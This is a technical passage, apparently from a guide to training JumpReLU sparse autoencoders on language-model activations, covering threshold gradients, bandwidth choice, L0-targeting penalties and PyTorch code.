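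The drawback is that thresholds rise slowly. With $\lambda = 0.001$, which Lieberum and colleagues used for some of their SAEs, the threshold of the isolated latent from the previous section settles at $\sqrt\lambda \approx 0.032$, about 32 times its starting value. Since $\log 32 \approx 3.5$, this rise takes at least 49,000 steps, or 200 million tokens, even if every batch pushes the threshold upwards. If only one batch in a hundred has a token in the window, Adam takes a larger step when one arrives, but the average speed still falls to about a tenth, so the rise takes 2 billion tokens.

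### Two faults in the pseudocode

Both faults were described earlier as sources of bias, and anyone copying the code needs to fix them. In the first, the sparsity loss passes activations to `step` instead of pre-activations. This looks like a slip, because the accompanying text describes passing pre-activations. According to a comment in the code, the forward function also returns them for this purpose, but its return line omits them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues revised the pseudocode after two readers found errors, but the revised version still has this fault.

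If the density $p$ is constant across the window, the penalty is halved because half the tokens in the window lie below the threshold and drop out. The $Np\varepsilon$ tokens in the window should each contribute $\lambda/(N\varepsilon)$ to the upward push, for a total of $\lambda p$, but only $\lambda p/2$ remains. The reconstruction term stays the same because `jumprelu` still receives pre-activations.

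The forward pass is identical in both versions, so the fault doesn't show up in the loss or L0, but a one-token test can detect it. With $\theta = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a pre-activation of 0.45, the derivative of `step` with respect to $\log\theta$ should be $-0.5/0.2 = -2.5$, but the faulty version gives 0.

The second fault is that the code first applies a ReLU to the pre-activations, which sets negative ones to zero and so puts them inside the window of any threshold below $\varepsilon/2$.

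Suppose that $\theta = 0.0004$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, so the window runs from −0.0001 to 0.0009. Suppose also that in a batch of 4,096 tokens, half have negative pre-activations and 2% have positive ones inside the window. The ReLU sets the negative pre-activations to zero, which puts all 2,048 of them inside the window. They add $500\lambda$ to the magnitude of the penalty's gradient with respect to the threshold, while the 82 positive ones add $20\lambda$. Leaving out the ReLU would be better, since only negative pre-activations above −0.0001 would then fall inside the window.

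The false push does little damage with the default settings, because thresholds start at 0.001, twice the soft floor it creates. But raising the bandwidth to 0.01 while leaving the starting threshold at 0.001 exposes every latent to the false push from the first step.

This PyTorch version avoids both faults. It passes pre-activations to both functions and excludes negative values from the window directly:

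```python
def window(z, theta):
    return (abs(z - theta) < eps / 2) & (z > 0)

class Step(torch.autograd.Function):
    @staticmethod
    def forward(ctx, z, theta):
        ctx.save_for_backward(z, theta)
        return (z > theta).float()

    @staticmethod
    def backward(ctx, g):
        z, theta = ctx.saved_tensors
        return None, -(g * window(z, theta)).sum(0) / eps

class JumpReLU(torch.autograd.Function):
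    @staticmethod
    def forward(ctx, z, theta):
        ctx.save_for_backward(z, theta)
        return z * (z > theta)

    @staticmethod
    def backward(ctx, g):
        z, theta = ctx.saved_tensors
        return g * (z > theta), -theta * (g * window(z, theta)).sum(0) / eps

def loss(x):
    theta = log_theta.exp()
    z = (x - b_dec) @ W_enc.T + b_enc
    x_hat = JumpReLU.apply(z, theta) @ W_dec.T + b_dec
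    error = ((x - x_hat) ** 2).sum(-1)
    l0 = Step.apply(z, theta).sum(-1)
    return (error + lam * l0).mean()
```

The code sums the tokens' gradients over dimension 0 because each latent has one threshold for the whole batch. It also subtracts the decoder bias from $x$ before encoding. In DeepMind's tests, this pre-encoder bias either made no difference or helped slightly, depending on the model and layer.

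### Optimiser, warm-ups and length

Adam usually also averages the gradient over recent steps, which is called momentum. Setting β₁ to 0 turns this off. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that low momentum gave slightly better SAEs in early tests. This is a little surprising, because few tokens fall inside any one window, which makes the gradient noisy, and averaging should reduce that noise. The team tried both momentum and larger batches for that reason, but *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs* reports that neither helped much for the same number of tokens. They think this is because each step moves a threshold so little that the noise averages out anyway.

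The learning rate rises from a tenth of its final value over the first 1,000 steps, while Adam's running averages are still unreliable. The sparsity coefficient rises linearly from zero over 10,000 steps, so latents have time to learn useful directions before the penalty reaches full strength. A latent whose threshold exceeds all its pre-activations never fires, so its encoder and decoder weights get no gradient.

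McDougall and colleagues lengthened the warm-up of $\lambda$ to 50,000 steps and replaced the plain L0 penalty with one that targets a chosen L0. The longer warm-up may make sense partly because thresholds move slowly. A threshold can only about double in 10,000 steps, but it can grow 33-fold in 50,000, which is roughly the growth needed to reach $\sqrt\lambda$ in the example above.

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 4 billion tokens, those with about a million latents on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. These runs took between one and four million steps. With 131,072 latents, a step took 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, so an 8-billion-token run takes about a day if activations can be read from disk fast enough. For one SAE on Gemma 2 9B, that means reading more than 1 GiB per second.

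Much shorter runs are risky with this recipe. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the SAELens library, recommends at least 2 billion tokens for the original loss. The guide's sample run for a ReLU SAE lasts 30,000 steps. At DeepMind's learning rate, a JumpReLU threshold could rise at most about eightfold in that many steps.

Lieberum and colleagues trained in 32-bit precision. Decode Research warns that SAEs often train poorly in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and isn't sure why. For JumpReLU SAEs, at least one cause is clearly that the thresholds never move if the code stores $\log\theta$ only in bfloat16. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near $\log 0.001 \approx -6.9$ are 0.03 apart, so an update of 0.00007 is lost to rounding. Lower precision is fine after training. Lieberum and colleagues found negligible loss from running their SAEs in bfloat16.

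### What to log, and what healthy curves look like

At the start of training, nearly half of the latents fire, because a latent's random direction is as likely to point with an input as against it. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, L0 therefore begins around 8,000 and usually has to fall about a hundredfold. This can happen very late in training. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that L0 hardly dropped, and that raising $\lambda$ seemed to do nothing, until a billion or more tokens into training, so a flat L0 after 300 million tokens does not prove there is a bug. The same post reports that the original recipe never worked in a toy model.

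A histogram of the log thresholds, $\log\theta$, helps distinguish a slow run from a broken one. All values start at −6.9 and should spread out and mostly rise, even while L0 looks flat. If they are still at −6.9 after tens of thousands of steps, the thresholds are getting no usable gradient, and the first things to check are the one-token test and the number format. A cluster at $\log(\varepsilon/2)$ suggests the ReLU fault.

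**FVU** should start far above 1. With 16 times as many latents as input entries and half of them firing, the first reconstructions are about eight times too long, which gives an FVU of around 50 or more. It should then drop quickly. A modest rise later is normal if L0 is falling at the same time, because reconstructions become less accurate when fewer latents fire. A rise without a fall in L0 has another cause, such as too high a learning rate.

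**Delta LM loss** is easiest to measure at checkpoints, because it requires running the language model. McDougall and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and left out special tokens. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error was close to zero on the first few tokens of a sequence and then rose rapidly, so short test sequences can make an SAE look better than it is. Comparing sites can also mislead, since McDougall and colleagues found consistently higher delta LM loss in the residual stream (the running sum that passes from layer to layer) than at the other sites, although FVU was similar.

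**Firing frequencies.** Most latents should fire rarely, with a long tail of more frequent ones. Counting dead latents takes a large sample. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured frequencies on about 10 million tokens. A latent that fires on one token in ten million has a 36% chance of never firing in that sample, but a less than 1% chance of never firing in the 51 million tokens that McDougall and colleagues used. An alternative that takes little compute during training is to record how many tokens have passed since each latent last fired.

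### Folding the scale and bias into the weights

The trained SAE expects inputs divided by $C$, and it subtracts the decoder bias before encoding. Lieberum and colleagues remove both requirements by changing the biases and thresholds once:

$$b'_{enc} = C\,(b_{enc} - W_{enc}\,b_{dec}), \qquad b'_{dec} = C\,b_{dec}, \qquad \theta' = C\,\theta$$

Both weight matrices stay the same. With raw inputs, every pre-activation and every threshold is $C$ times larger, so exactly the same latents fire. Their activations and the reconstruction are also $C$ times larger, which puts the output back on the language model's scale.

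The last of the three changes, scaling the thresholds, is easy to forget. If $C = 100$ and a latent learned a threshold of 0.03, it needs a threshold of 3 on raw inputs. If the threshold stayed at 0.03, the latent would fire on many weak pre-activations that training had excluded, and L0 would jump. Running a few thousand tokens through both versions catches this, since L0 should match apart from rounding. The thresholds in the published Gemma Scope weights are also on the raw scale, so comparing them between layers requires dividing by each layer's $C$ first.

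## Choosing the bandwidth and the starting threshold

JumpReLU SAEs have two settings that ReLU SAEs lack, the bandwidth ε and the starting threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues list these among the method's limitations, although setting both to 0.001 worked for them on models ranging from a single-layer model to Gemma 2 9B. That value assumes inputs with a mean squared length of 1, as do all the figures below unless another scale is given. On a different scale, or in a much shorter run, 0.001 can be a poor choice for both.

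### Symptoms of a bad bandwidth

Lieberum and colleagues describe how the trade-off between bias and noise affects a trained SAE. If ε is too large, the SAE is sparse but reconstructs less well than it could. If ε is too small, the thresholds fail to train and the SAE never becomes sparse. They chose ε = 0.001 after sweeps across several layers and sites.

A wide window can reduce fidelity. The threshold of the isolated latent from earlier should settle at $\sqrt\lambda$ but settles about ε/8 too high. With $\lambda = 6 \times 10^{-4}$, the right value is 0.0245. A bandwidth of 0.001 raises the threshold by 0.5%, and a bandwidth of 0.03 raises it by 16%, which makes the latent drop some activations worth keeping. Lowering λ brings L0 back up, but it can't correct the error for every latent, because the size of the error depends on how each latent's pre-activations are distributed.

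The trouble with a narrow window is that it is usually empty. The expected number of tokens inside it, per batch, is

$$m = N\,\varepsilon\,p(\theta)$$

Suppose a feature occurs on 1% of tokens, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 0.3. The density $p$ is 0.01/0.3, or about 0.033. With a batch of 4,096 tokens and ε = 0.001, $m$ is 0.14. About 87% of batches have no token in the window, and those batches don't change the threshold.

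### How long a threshold takes to climb

Dividing the change in $\log\theta$ by the learning rate, as before, gives about 46,000 steps, or 190 million tokens, for the threshold to rise from 0.001 to 0.0245. This is close to the shortest possible time, because it assumes that every batch pushes the threshold upwards, that the gradient keeps roughly the same size, and that the learning rate is at its full value throughout.

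Empty batches make the climb longer. If tokens land in the window independently and each pushes upwards equally hard, the mean gradient is proportional to $m$ and its root mean square, by which Adam divides it, to $\sqrt{m + m^2}$. The average speed is then the learning rate multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+m}}$$

For $m = 0.14$ this factor is 0.35, and the climb takes about 130,000 steps. The table shows the same calculation for other bandwidths, with the density held at 0.033, alongside the error in the final threshold.

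| ε | Tokens in the window per batch | Batches with none | Steps to climb | Tokens to climb | Error in the final threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 99% | 400,000 | 1.6 billion | +0.05% |
| 0.001 | 0.14 | 87% | 130,000 | 540 million | +0.5% |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 26% | 60,000 | 250 million | +5% |
| 0.03 | 4.1 | 2% | 51,000 | 210 million | +16% |

The threshold rises more slowly near the end than the table suggests, because once it passes $\sqrt{\lambda/2}$, or 0.017, tokens with pre-activations just below it start to lower it while those just above it still raise it.

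For this latent, 0.01 looks like a reasonable compromise, since it halves the climb for an error of 5%. DeepMind's sweeps favoured 0.001, and I would guess—from the arithmetic alone—

that the length of its runs is the reason. In a run of 8 billion tokens, a climb of half a billion is affordable and the final error matters more. In a run of 500 million tokens, this latent's threshold would still be climbing at the end.

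With a higher starting value, the threshold has less far to grow, but it grows at the same rate. Starting from 0.01, it only has to grow by a factor of 2.45, which takes at least 13,000 steps.

Much of the threshold's climb from 0.001 also has little effect on L0. Gemma 2 9B has activation vectors with 3,584 entries. If inputs have length 1 and are equally likely to point in any direction, a random latent's pre-activations have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3{,}584}$, or about 0.017. At a threshold of 0.001, 48% of latents fire on a token, compared with 27% at 0.01. This tenfold climb takes at least 33,000 steps and cuts L0 by less than half. The remaining climb to 0.0245 takes at least 13,000 steps and cuts the share to 7%. Training changes the encoder too, so real numbers will differ, but this helps explain the long flat stretch in L0 that *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really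 good* describes.

Starting too high is worse than starting too low. A threshold of 0.1 would be six standard deviations from the mean, so practically no latent would fire. The windows around the thresholds would also be empty, so there would be no gradient to bring the thresholds back down.

### Why such a noisy estimate works

Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who conceived the training method, suggested in a forum discussion that the penalty only matters for the more frequent latents, which may fire several times in a batch. Rare latents get very little signal. In an SAE with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 70, the average latent fires on about 0.05% of tokens. With the same spread of strengths as before, its window contains a token in fewer than 1% of batches, and its threshold would need about 2 billion tokens to climb.

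But a latent whose threshold is much too low fires often, including on many tokens that don't contain its feature, and many of those tokens have pre-activations near the threshold. For the random latent above, the density near zero is about 24, so about 98 tokens in the first batch have pre-activations in a window of width 0.001. The signal is strongest when the threshold is furthest below where it should be, and it weakens as the latent becomes more selective.

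The numbers also fit the team's other explanation, that the noise averages out over many small steps. Even at its maximum speed, a threshold needs about 143 steps to move by 1%. During that time, about 19 tokens fall in the window of the latent that fires on 1% of tokens, so the relevant sample is much larger than one batch.

This also suggests why larger batches and momentum did little for the DeepMind team when the number of tokens stayed the same. Quadrupling the batch to 16,384 raises $m$ from 0.14 to 0.54 and makes the threshold move 1.7 times as far per step. But the same number of tokens then allows only a quarter as many steps, so at the same learning rate the threshold takes 1.3 billion tokens to climb instead of 540 million. Momentum smooths the updates but leaves their average size about the same.

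### Kernels and per-latent bandwidths

Empty windows may also explain why the kernel's shape made so little difference in the earlier comparison, which used SAEs trained on 2 billion tokens. When most windows are empty, how a kernel weights the few tokens inside the others has little effect.

Some kernels take negative values in places, which reduces the bias when the estimated quantity is smooth. One is the Silverman kernel, which the Kempner Institute's *JumpSAE*, part of a library for training SAEs, uses by default with a bandwidth of 0.001. This reduction in bias mostly disappears here because the reconstruction term $I$ jumps at the threshold. For the isolated latent, the rectangular kernel underestimates $I$ by $0.25\,\varepsilon\theta$, and the Silverman kernel in its usual form by about $0.7\,\varepsilon\theta$.

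The same ε also gives different widths for different kernels. The rectangle extends ε/2 to either side of the threshold, so its standard deviation is about 0.29ε. A standard Gaussian kernel has a standard deviation of ε, about 3.5 times as large. Unless ε is rescaled when the kernel changes, the comparison will mix the effects of shape and width.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspect that statistical methods for selecting a bandwidth could replace the sweep. A common rule of thumb for bell-shaped distributions gives a rectangle about 0.012 wide for the random latent and a batch of 4,096, twelve times DeepMind's value. However, the rule is designed to estimate the whole distribution accurately from a single batch, while training needs an accurate estimate at only one point and can average over many batches.

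Rajamanoharan suspects that a single ε is too narrow for some latents and too wide for others, and that giving each latent its own bandwidth would improve results. The difficulty is finding a reliable way to adapt the bandwidths during training. Making each bandwidth proportional to its latent's threshold would be simple and would keep the window above zero, but latents with the lowest thresholds would then have the narrowest windows.

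### Settings in use

Published values differ by a factor of 2,000, but much of the difference comes from the scale of the inputs. Dividing ε and θ by the typical norm of the input vectors puts them on DeepMind's scale.

Decode Research's example for the original loss sets both the bandwidth and the starting threshold to 0.01. On DeepMind's scale, that is about 0.0003, a third of DeepMind's own setting of 0.001, because the example scales inputs to an average length of $\sqrt n$, which is 32 for its 1,024 entries. Such low settings are consistent with the guide's advice to raise the bandwidth, and possibly the starting threshold, if L0 hasn't fallen by the end of training.

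Version 6 of SAELens raised the default bandwidth from 0.001 to 0.05 and the default starting threshold from 0.001 to 0.01, to make training more responsive. The window now initially runs from −0.015 to 0.035, so some negative pre-activations can push the threshold up. This does little harm on inputs of length $\sqrt n$, because thresholds have to rise far above 0.035 anyway. On inputs of length 1, code that sets negative pre-activations to zero would create a soft floor at 0.025, which is above the isolated latent's proper threshold of 0.0245.

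In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used much higher settings. They trained SAEs on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features, following DeepMind's procedure but raising both the bandwidth and the starting threshold to 1.0. Their inputs have an average length of 28, so 1.0 corresponds to about 0.035 on DeepMind's scale. Most features have an average strength of 4 to 5 when present, so the thresholds start well below the true activations. The SAEs performed well and had few dead latents. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that the original method never worked in a toy model, and unsuitable settings may have been part of the reason. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also adjusted λ automatically during training, so their results can't be attributed to the higher settings alone.

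Anthropic uses a bandwidth of ε = 2 on inputs of average length $\sqrt n$. For $n = 3{,}584$, this equals 0.033 on DeepMind's scale, 33 times DeepMind's bandwidth. The value doesn't transfer directly, because in Anthropic's method the bandwidth also affects which tokens train the encoder. Anthropic's starting threshold is ambiguous. Anthropic defines $t$ as the log threshold and initialises it to 0.1, which would make the threshold $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. Decode Research's version of the recipe starts the threshold itself at 0.1.

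In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that training SAEs on raw Gemma 2 2B activations was stable in shallow layers but increasingly unstable in deeper ones. Dividing the activations by their global standard deviation fixed this for the Gemma models. For most other models, they divided each vector by its own root mean square, which gives every vector a length of $\sqrt n$. They could then use the same core settings across language and image models, including a starting threshold of 0.5 for JumpReLU SAEs. These SAEs have an L1 penalty, so the result is better evidence for rescaling than for that threshold.

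| Setting | Typical input length | ε | Starting θ | ε on DeepMind's scale | θ on DeepMind's scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Decode Research, original loss | 32 (n = 1,024) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| SAELens 6 defaults | chosen by the user, here 32 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 28 (n = 768) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
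| Anthropic | 60 (n = 3,584) | 2 | 1.1, or 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.018, or 0.002 |
| Hu and colleagues | 64 (n = 4,096) | – | 0.5 | – | 0.008 |

If someone kept DeepMind's settings but left the input vectors a hundred times longer, the first batch would put about one token in a random latent's window instead of 98. The threshold would also have to climb a hundred times higher, which would take at least 66,000 more steps.

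### Tuning both settings on a new model

This procedure is for the original L0 loss with DeepMind's optimiser settings. The numerical limits are rules of thumb based on the estimates above.

1. **Fix the input scale.** Scale the activations to a mean squared length of 1, and convert any borrowed settings to match.

2. **Choose a starting threshold that suits the length of the run.** Use $\sqrt\lambda$ as a rough target and divide the log of the target over the starting value by the learning rate. If the result is more than about a tenth of the planned steps, start higher. By this rule, a start of 0.001 needs a run of nearly 2 billion tokens, close to the minimum that Decode Research recommends. Keep the starting threshold above ε/2, so that the window stays positive, and below about $1/\sqrt n$, so that roughly a sixth of the latents or more fire at the start.

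3. **Count the tokens in the window.** With the earlier code, `window(z, theta).sum(0)` gives the count for each latent. On the first batch, a typical count should be around $0.4\,N\varepsilon\sqrt n$, provided the threshold starts well below $1/\sqrt n$. A count far from this suggests a mistake in the scaling, or inputs that are concentrated in a few directions.

4. **Measure how fast the thresholds move.** After the warm-ups, record the average change in $\log\theta$ over 1,000 steps and divide it by 1,000 times the learning rate. If the result is close to 1, the thresholds are rising about as fast as they can, and a wider window won't help much. Start them higher or train for longer. If it is close to 0 while L0 is still far too high, the signal is too weak or too noisy, so raise ε first.

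5. **Sweep the bandwidth at equal L0.** Try 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01, raising the starting threshold where necessary to keep it above ε/2. A different ε changes L0 even when λ stays the same, so adjust λ until the runs have similar L0 before comparing their FVU and delta LM loss. If a wider window gives worse reconstruction at the same L0, it is too wide.

6. **Run the sweep until the thresholds level off.** Short pilot runs favour wide windows and high starting thresholds because these get thresholds into place sooner, even if a narrower window would give a better SAE in the full run. If long pilots are too expensive, take the best two settings from the short sweep and compare them once at full length.

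Steps 2 to 4 need repeating if the batch size or learning rate changes, because the batch size affects how many tokens fall in the window and the learning rate affects how fast the thresholds can rise.

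## Reaching a chosen number of active latents

The plain penalty adds λ to the loss for each active latent, but it doesn't fix L0. An isolated latent keeps activations above about $\sqrt\lambda$, and how many exceed that depends on the layer, the width and the data. Anyone who wants an L0 of 50 has to train SAEs at several values of λ and keep the one with the closest L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues swept λ like this to draw their curves of fidelity against sparsity. Such sweeps take a lot of compute for a collection like Gemma Scope 2, which includes SAEs with an L0 of 10 and of 100 for every layer of five models. TopK SAEs don't have this problem, because $k$ is the L0. A JumpReLU SAE can be trained to reach a chosen L0 by using a different penalty or changing λ during training.

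### A squared penalty

Rajamanoharan and colleagues propose penalising the distance from a target $L^*$:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{L0}{L^*}-1\right)^2$$

L0 is still a sum of step functions, so the same pseudo-derivatives work. By the chain rule, the new penalty acts like the plain one with a coefficient that depends on the current count:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2\lambda}{L^*}\left(\frac{L0}{L^*}-1\right)$$

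When more latents are active than the target number, this coefficient is positive and pushes thresholds up. When fewer are active, it is negative, so each extra active latent lowers the penalty, and thresholds fall.

When L0 equals the target, $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$ is zero and only the reconstruction error remains. Reducing that error normally takes more active latents, so L0 should settle a little above the target. Suppose a layer needs a plain coefficient of 6 × 10⁻⁴ to hold L0 near 100. With a target of 100, $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$ reaches that value at an L0 of 103 if λ = 1, and at nearly 130 if λ = 0.1.

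Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the penalty with λ = 1 on the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs ended close to their targets, and their fidelity at a given L0 was similar to that of SAEs trained with the plain penalty.

The squared penalty is very strong early in training. If L0 starts at 8,000 and the target is 100, $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.58 at λ = 1, about 2,600 times the value needed in the end. Adam keeps the thresholds from jumping, but the large early gradients stay in its running average of squared gradients. With β₂ = 0.999, the square root of that average, which Adam divides by, takes about 14,000 steps to shrink a thousandfold. This is another reason to warm λ up slowly.

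### The scale factor in Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues use a differently scaled version:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\left(L0-L^*\right)^2, \qquad \lambda_{\text{eff}} = 4\lambda\left(\frac{L0}{L^*}-1\right)$$

In the formula as printed, setting $\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda$ shows that the gradient matches the plain penalty's at $L0 = 1.25L^*$. At $L0 = 2L^*$ it is four times the plain penalty's, so the paper's claim that the factor $2/L^*$ makes the two roughly match there is wrong for this formula.

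| Penalty | $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$ at $L^*$ | at $1.25L^*$ | at $2L^*$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain, $\lambda L0$ | $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | 0 | $\lambda/(2L^*)$ | $2\lambda/L^*$ |
| McDougall and colleagues | 0 | $\lambda$ | $4\lambda$ |

The two penalties are equal at $2L^*$, where both formulas give $2\lambda L^*$, but their gradients are not. The paper may have compared penalties when it meant to compare gradients, or the 2 may belong in the denominator, since a factor of $1/(2L^*)$ would make the statement about gradients true. The two readings differ by a factor of four in the strength of the penalty, so it is safer to tune λ than to copy it.

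In either case λ should be well above the coefficient that the plain penalty would need. If λ equals that coefficient, L0 can settle up to 25% above the target under the printed formula. With a λ ten times larger, the overshoot is at most 2.5%. Multiplying McDougall and colleagues' λ by $2L^*$ gives the equivalent λ in the other paper. For a target of 100, a λ of 0.005 in their formula is equivalent to the λ of 1 in the layer 20 test.

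### Squaring each token's count

Both papers write the squared penalty for a single token. Averaging it over tokens gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{L0}{L^*}-1\right)^2\right] = \left(\frac{\overline{L0}}{L^*}-1\right)^2 + \frac{\text{Var}(L0)}{(L^*)^2}$$

where $\overline{L0}$ is the mean count. The first term holds the mean near the target. The second penalises any variation between tokens, even when the mean is exactly right. Two tokens with 50 and 150 active latents incur an average penalty of 0.25λ for a target of 100, while two tokens with 100 each incur none. This works against one of the attractions of a threshold, which is that a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.

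At λ = 1, one more active latent adds 0.01 to the loss on the token with 150 active latents and subtracts 0.01 on the token with 50. Both changes are about 17 times the size of the plain coefficient in the earlier example. A latent has only one threshold, though, so training adjusts it according to the average effect over the tokens where the latent is close to that threshold. The threshold ends up too high if most of those tokens have many active latents, and too low if most have few.

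The variance term can also lower the mean below the target. If moving the thresholds scales every token's count by the same factor, the penalty is smallest at a mean of $L^*/(1+c^2)$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the counts divided by their mean. For $c = 0.3$, that is 8% below the target. The reconstruction error favors a higher mean, so a mean close to the target doesn't show that the variance term is harmless. The layer 20 test suggests that any loss of fidelity was small there, but it compared only average counts.

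The simple fix is to average over the batch before squaring. With the code from the training section, that means replacing the L0 term in the loss:

```python
mean_l0 = Step.apply(z, theta).sum(-1).mean()
sparsity = lam * (mean_l0 / target - 1) ** 2
```

Every token in the batch then has the same $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$, as with the plain penalty. The variance term almost disappears, because the mean of 4,096 counts varies very little.

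### Adjusting λ during training

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep the plain penalty and let a controller change λ. It tracks a smoothed L0 and, after each batch, multiplies λ by $1+\Delta$ if L0 is above the target or by $1-\Delta$ if it is below, where

$$\Delta = 3\times10^{-4}\; g\,\tanh\left(10\,\frac{|L0-L^*|}{L^*}\right)$$

The factor $g$ is normally 1 but drops to 0.01 while L0 is moving towards the target. The hyperbolic tangent caps the step, so λ changes by at most 0.03% per batch and takes at least about 2,300 batches to double. The controller keeps λ between 0.01 and 100 times its initial value.

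Unlike the squared penalty, this method has no built-in offset from the target. λ keeps changing whenever L0 is off target, so L0 can settle only at the target. The penalty per active latent is also the same for every token, so it doesn't push tokens toward having the same number of active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the controller to compare SAE designs at matched L0s from 15 to 45.

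λ can overshoot because thresholds respond to it with a delay. An isolated latent's threshold settles at $\sqrt\lambda$, so $\log\theta$ has to move half as far as $\log\lambda$, or up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per step. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is fast enough if the code trains log thresholds with Adam. DeepMind's rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ is too slow, so the constant in $\Delta$ should probably be below 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ with that recipe.

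A JumpReLU SAE can get close to its target number of active latents, though less exactly than a design that fixes the count, such as BatchTopK. BatchTopK fixes the average count by keeping the largest activations across a whole batch, so the count can still vary between tokens. *ClasSAE* (2026) compares several designs at a target of about 380. JumpReLU reached 383.3 ± 3.2 and BatchTopK reached 381.1 ± 0.07.

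### When noise pushes L0 off target

A squared penalty doesn't guarantee that an SAE will reach the target L0. Baker and Li (2025) found this in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* when they added random noise to the pre-activations, hoping it would make SAEs learn more general features. They trained JumpReLU SAEs with 2,048 latents on a one-layer language model, using the penalty $(L0/L^*-1)^2$ with a target $L^*$ of 256.

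| Standard deviation of the noise at the start | Final L0 |
| --- | --- |
| none | 269.5 |
| 0.135 | 268 |
| 0.223 | 331 |
| 0.368 | 203 |
| 0.607 | 122 |

Without noise, L0 ended 5% above the target, which fits the argument that the squared penalty settles slightly high. With the most noise, L0 fell to less than half the target. Baker and Li attribute this to noise pushing pre-activations below their thresholds faster than the penalty could lower the thresholds. Another possible cause is that noisy latents make the reconstruction worse, so training can reduce the reconstruction error by using fewer of them. Neither explanation obviously accounts for the overshoot to 331.

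Ordinary training adds no such noise, and Baker and Li studied only one layer of one small model. Still, their results are a good reason to measure the L0 of a finished SAE instead of assuming it equals the target.

### Is there a correct L0?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features. Researchers usually treat L0 as a preference instead, choosing lower values to make the SAE easier to interpret or higher values to make it more faithful.

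The smallest toy model has five features at right angles to each other. Each is present 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. One of them, the shared feature, tends to occur together with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. When an SAE started at this correct solution and was trained with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on some of the shared feature's direction. If the shared feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, those latents took on a negative amount of its direction. The latents did not mix features when the features were uncorrelated.

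Latents mix features because doing so lowers the reconstruction error when too few latents can be active to represent every feature present. Suppose feature A occurs alone on 40% of tokens and together with feature B on another 40%, always with strength 1, and neither occurs on the rest. Only one latent may fire per token. If each feature has its own latent, the SAE misses one feature whenever both occur, and the average squared error is 0.4. Tilting A's latent towards B, so that its direction is proportional to 0.6A + 0.4B, cuts the error to 0.154. Using one latent for A alone and the other for the pair removes the error, but then no latent represents B by itself.

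The paper proves a more general result for TopK SAEs whose encoder and decoder share weights. If some tokens contain more features than the SAE may use, the correct solution isn't even a local minimum of the error. The proof doesn't explain the negative mixing, so the evidence for that is experimental. The paper attributes negative mixing to the sign of an average product of feature strengths, but the proof holds only when that product is positive.

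The same reasoning suggests a weaker effect in JumpReLU SAEs at any λ above zero. A latent's threshold removes weak occurrences of its feature, and other latents active on those tokens can reduce the error by learning a little of that feature's direction. If feature strengths in language models extend down to zero, this pressure may be small over some range of L0 without disappearing at any value.

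A larger toy model had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 11, the SAE again learned every feature. With 18, it mixed some features but still got many latents right. With 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, yet the SAE's squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct features limited to the same L0. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting fidelity against sparsity, which would make the wrong SAE look better here. This is a serious problem, at least when L0 is too low.

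An L0 that is too low early in training also does lasting damage. In the same toy model, SAEs whose L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to 11 learned the correct features, while those whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end. DeepMind's recipe approaches its final L0 from above, because λ warms up from zero. For SAEs that span several layers, McDougall and colleagues also start with a high target and lower it over 50,000 steps, mainly to keep training stable. A controller that overshoots and temporarily drives L0 far too low could do damage that wouldn't be visible in the final L0.

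Starting with a high L0 can also cause problems. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) trains SAEs on attention outputs, which mostly occupy a small subspace, and initialises the latents' directions inside it. When L0 stayed near half the number of input entries for a long time, the directions drifted out of that subspace. The paper kept L0 low from the start by fixing λ and setting the encoder biases to zero. Because this problem concerns a special initialisation, it matters less for most runs than the toy result in the other direction.

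### Looking for the correct L0 in a language model

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so *Sparse but Wrong* needs a sign of mixing that doesn't depend on them. It uses the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

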